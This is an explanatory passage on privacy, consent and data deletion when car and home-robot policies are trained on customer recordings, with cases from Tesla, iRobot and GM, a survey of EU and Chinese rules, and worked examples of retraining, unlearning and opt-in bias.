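The table shows the effects of refusing only fleet-learning clips. Turning off Tesla's collection of road data can also disable live traffic information and route planning. An owner who wants the car to send nothing must ask Tesla to deactivate the car's connection, which also ends over-the-air updates and so delays safety fixes. Tesla warns that deactivation could lead to "reduced functionality, serious damage, or inoperability".

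### Cases that tested the promises

Nine former Tesla employees told Stecklow and colleagues that staff shared recordings from customers' cars in internal chats between 2019 and 2022. They described clips of a naked man approaching a car and of a Tesla hitting a child on a bike. The reporters could not obtain any of the recordings or establish how widespread the sharing was, and some former staff said they had only seen clips shared for work purposes.

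The employees had such recordings because Tesla used them for training. Teslas had trouble backing out of garages, for example, so labellers marked objects in videos filmed inside customers' garages. But sharing clips as jokes did nothing to train the cars. Tesla also promised customers that recordings were anonymous, but seven former employees said their software could show where a recording was made, which would let a viewer find a customer's garage on a map even if the clip had no name attached.

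A Tesla owner filed a proposed class action against the company the day after the report appeared (Mollman, 2023, *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations*). A week later, US senators Markey and Blumenthal (2023) asked Musk whether executives had known about the sharing.

In 2020, workers in Venezuela who were labelling training images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner posted at least 15 of them in social media groups. One showed a woman on the toilet. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that the images came from paid testers and employees, not customers, and that all of them had signed consent agreements.

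The agreement that several testers shared with the magazine covered machine learning but did not mention that people outside iRobot would look at the images to label them. iRobot said separate agreements covered tests that collected images for labelling. Testers reacted very differently to the practice and had understood consent to "machine learning" in different ways. One, who worked in IT, thought iRobot had disclosed the collection responsibly but objected to a system that let a contractor export the images. Another had expected people to check only the exceptions.

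The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that General Motors (GM) collected and sold data on drivers' precise locations and driving behaviour without their consent. Insurers could use such data to set prices. The case was not about model training. The final order, issued in January 2026, bans GM from giving the data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected vehicles, with some exceptions, and must let US customers request copies of their data and ask for its deletion.

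The order covers use as well as sale, so it would probably apply if GM trained a driving policy on this data. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) explains that the permission has to be separate from a general privacy policy. The firm's summary of the covered data includes location, hard braking and radio listening, but not camera video, so it is less clear that the order would protect a clip without location data.

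### The rules on purpose, access and export

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a specific purpose and a lawful basis for each use of personal data. The basis can be the customer's consent, the need to carry out a contract, or the company's legitimate interests, provided the customer's interests don't outweigh them. A robot maker could rely on its contract when an employee looks into a customer's kitchen through a robot's cameras to open the dishwasher. Training a policy for other customers is a different purpose and isn't needed to open this customer's dishwasher, so the maker would probably need consent or a strong case based on legitimate interests.

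Under the GDPR, customers can withdraw consent at any time and can object to uses based on legitimate interests. Tesla asks for consent to fleet-learning clips but cites its legitimate interests for using data from the camera system to improve its cars. Neither basis would easily cover sharing recordings as jokes in Tesla's internal chats. A German privacy lawyer told Stecklow and colleagues that it would be hard to justify circulating recordings for reasons unrelated to the car's safety or functions. The GDPR also makes consent doubtful if a company requires it for a service that doesn't need the data, so NEO's maker probably couldn't rely on consent in Europe if it required buyers to allow training on their data.

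The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets people who own or rent a connected product request the data that its maker can readily obtain, or have the data sent to another company, such as a repairer. These users may not use the data to develop a competing product. The maker needs a contract with the user before it can use non-personal data, such as motor temperatures. Customers therefore have some control over the recordings, but not over what the policy learned from them, because the Act doesn't cover the results of a company's own substantial processing.

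China's vehicle data rules, in force since October 2021, urge companies to process data inside the car and not to collect any by default. Outside video that shows faces or number plates counts as "important data", which companies must store in China unless a security assessment allows them to export it. A carmaker that wants its worldwide policy to learn from video recorded on Chinese streets may therefore have to train it partly in China. Chinese customers can also require a company to delete sensitive personal data, including video, within ten working days, which is probably too little time to also retrain and test a policy that learned from the data.

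### Deleting a clip after training

Suppose a customer's clips helped train version 4 of a home robot's policy, and version 8 is running by the time she asks the maker to delete them. The maker first has to find the clips, which it can't do if it removed every link to her robot to protect her privacy. Without those links, it also couldn't trace poisoned recordings to their source. As a compromise, the robot could keep a random code for each clip it sends, so that only the owner could show which clips came from her home.

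Next, the maker deletes the clips and everything made from them, including labels, regression tests and simulated copies of her kitchen. This prevents further training on them but doesn't change version 8's weights.

Retraining removes the direct influence of the customer's clips. In the loop's notation, version 4 came from $\mathrm{Train}(\pi_3, D_3)$, so the maker returns to $\pi_3$, takes her clips out of $D_3$ and repeats every round of training up to version 8. The later recordings, $D_4$ to $D_7$, don't show her home, but they carry some indirect influence because the robots that made them were running policies that had learned from her clips.

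A maker that has kept its old data and weights can undo the effect of a customer's clips on a trained model, so a lawyer quoted by TechRadar overstates the difficulty in calling such a model nearly impossible to unwind completely. Undoing it separately for each request would still be impractical. If 100,000 customers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of asking in any month, the maker would receive about three requests a day. It could instead retrain from the original pretrained model twice a year, leaving out all deleted clips. A deleted clip would then influence the policy for about six months at most, plus the time needed to test and install the new release.

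Approximate unlearning tries to get the same result by adjusting the existing weights. If training has minimised the average error over $n$ recordings, removing recording $z$ changes the weights $w$ to roughly

$$w_{\text{new}} \approx w + \frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, w)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(z, w)$ is the gradient of the error on that recording, and $H$ measures how the average error curves around $w$. Suppose a policy's only weight is its grip height, which it set to 10 cm by averaging 1,000 recordings. Her recording was one of them, at 15 cm. With squared error, the gradient is $2(10 - 15) = -10$ and $H$ is 2, so the update lowers the height from 10 cm to 9.995 cm. Retraining without her recording gives the same height to within 0.00001 cm.

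For a policy with two billion weights, $H$ has about four quintillion entries, so any practical method has to approximate it crudely. The maker can check whether the policy still makes smaller errors on her clips than on similar clips it wasn't trained on. If it does, traces of her clips remain, but finding no difference doesn't prove that they are gone. The maker also needs to test the unlearned version for regressions, like any other candidate release.

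The most drastic remedy is an order to delete the model. In 2021, the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. A robot maker under such an order could go back to the last version trained without the unlawful data, but this would carry the usual risks of a rollback. A regulator could reduce those risks by setting a deadline for a replacement trained without that data and restricting what the robots may do until then.

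It is also unclear whether the GDPR's right to deletion covers a model's weights. The EU's data protection regulators concluded in December 2024 that this depends on the model, mainly on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. A policy that outputs only movements probably reveals less than a world model, which generates images and might reproduce one of a customer's kitchen.

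### Opt-in, opt-out and collective control

The case for opt-in is that training on recordings from a home is intrusive and that people who never changed a setting may not know it is happening. Many of the Roomba testers were surprised even though they had all signed agreements. Opt-in also gives a company a reason to explain what it does, because it gets no data from people it fails to persuade.

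The main objection is that people who agree differ from those who don't, and other people bear some of the consequences. Suppose 20% of a car fleet's driving is on rural roads. If 60% of city owners opt in but only 20% of rural owners do, rural roads supply

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 7.7\%$$

of the data. With an opt-out that 5% of city owners and 15% of rural owners use, the share is 18.3%. If the policy then handles rural bends badly, the cyclist it hits had no part in either decision. In homes, the families most likely to refuse may be those with young children or medical equipment, where a robot's mistakes could do the most harm.

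This is a good argument for measuring the gaps, but a weaker one for taking data by default. A carmaker can sample rural clips more often, pay rural drivers to take part or send its own test cars. In a fleet of over a million cars, even a 20% opt-in rate leaves plenty of rural driving for triggers to select from. Refusals are a bigger problem for a home robot maker because it has fewer customers and their homes differ more. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* predicts that remote operators will help companies such as 1X gather that variety, but calls this a difficult way to collect the right data. Such a company could pay some households properly for recordings. iRobot's testers got gift cards worth $30 to $120 for several weeks of use.

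An opt-out default is easier to defend for short road clips that the company can't trace to a customer, provided that refusing is simple and the car still gets safety updates. Federated learning would send less data off the machine under either default, but customers would still need a say in whether their data are used to train the policy.

Customers also have little bargaining power when they choose individually, since a company will hardly change its policy if one owner in a million refuses. Under collective governance, customers would choose representatives to negotiate over who may view recordings, how long the company keeps them and what else it may train on them. The representatives could inspect labelling software, which an individual owner can't do. They might have noticed that Tesla's software showed locations. They could also agree to share more road data in return for proof that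 it improves safety in places with few recordings.

But a majority of customers could accept terms that expose a minority, such as people who receive care at home. Representatives who depend on the company for information might also approve whatever it proposes. Collective terms should therefore limit what the company may do, and each household should still be able to refuse to share recordings from inside its home.
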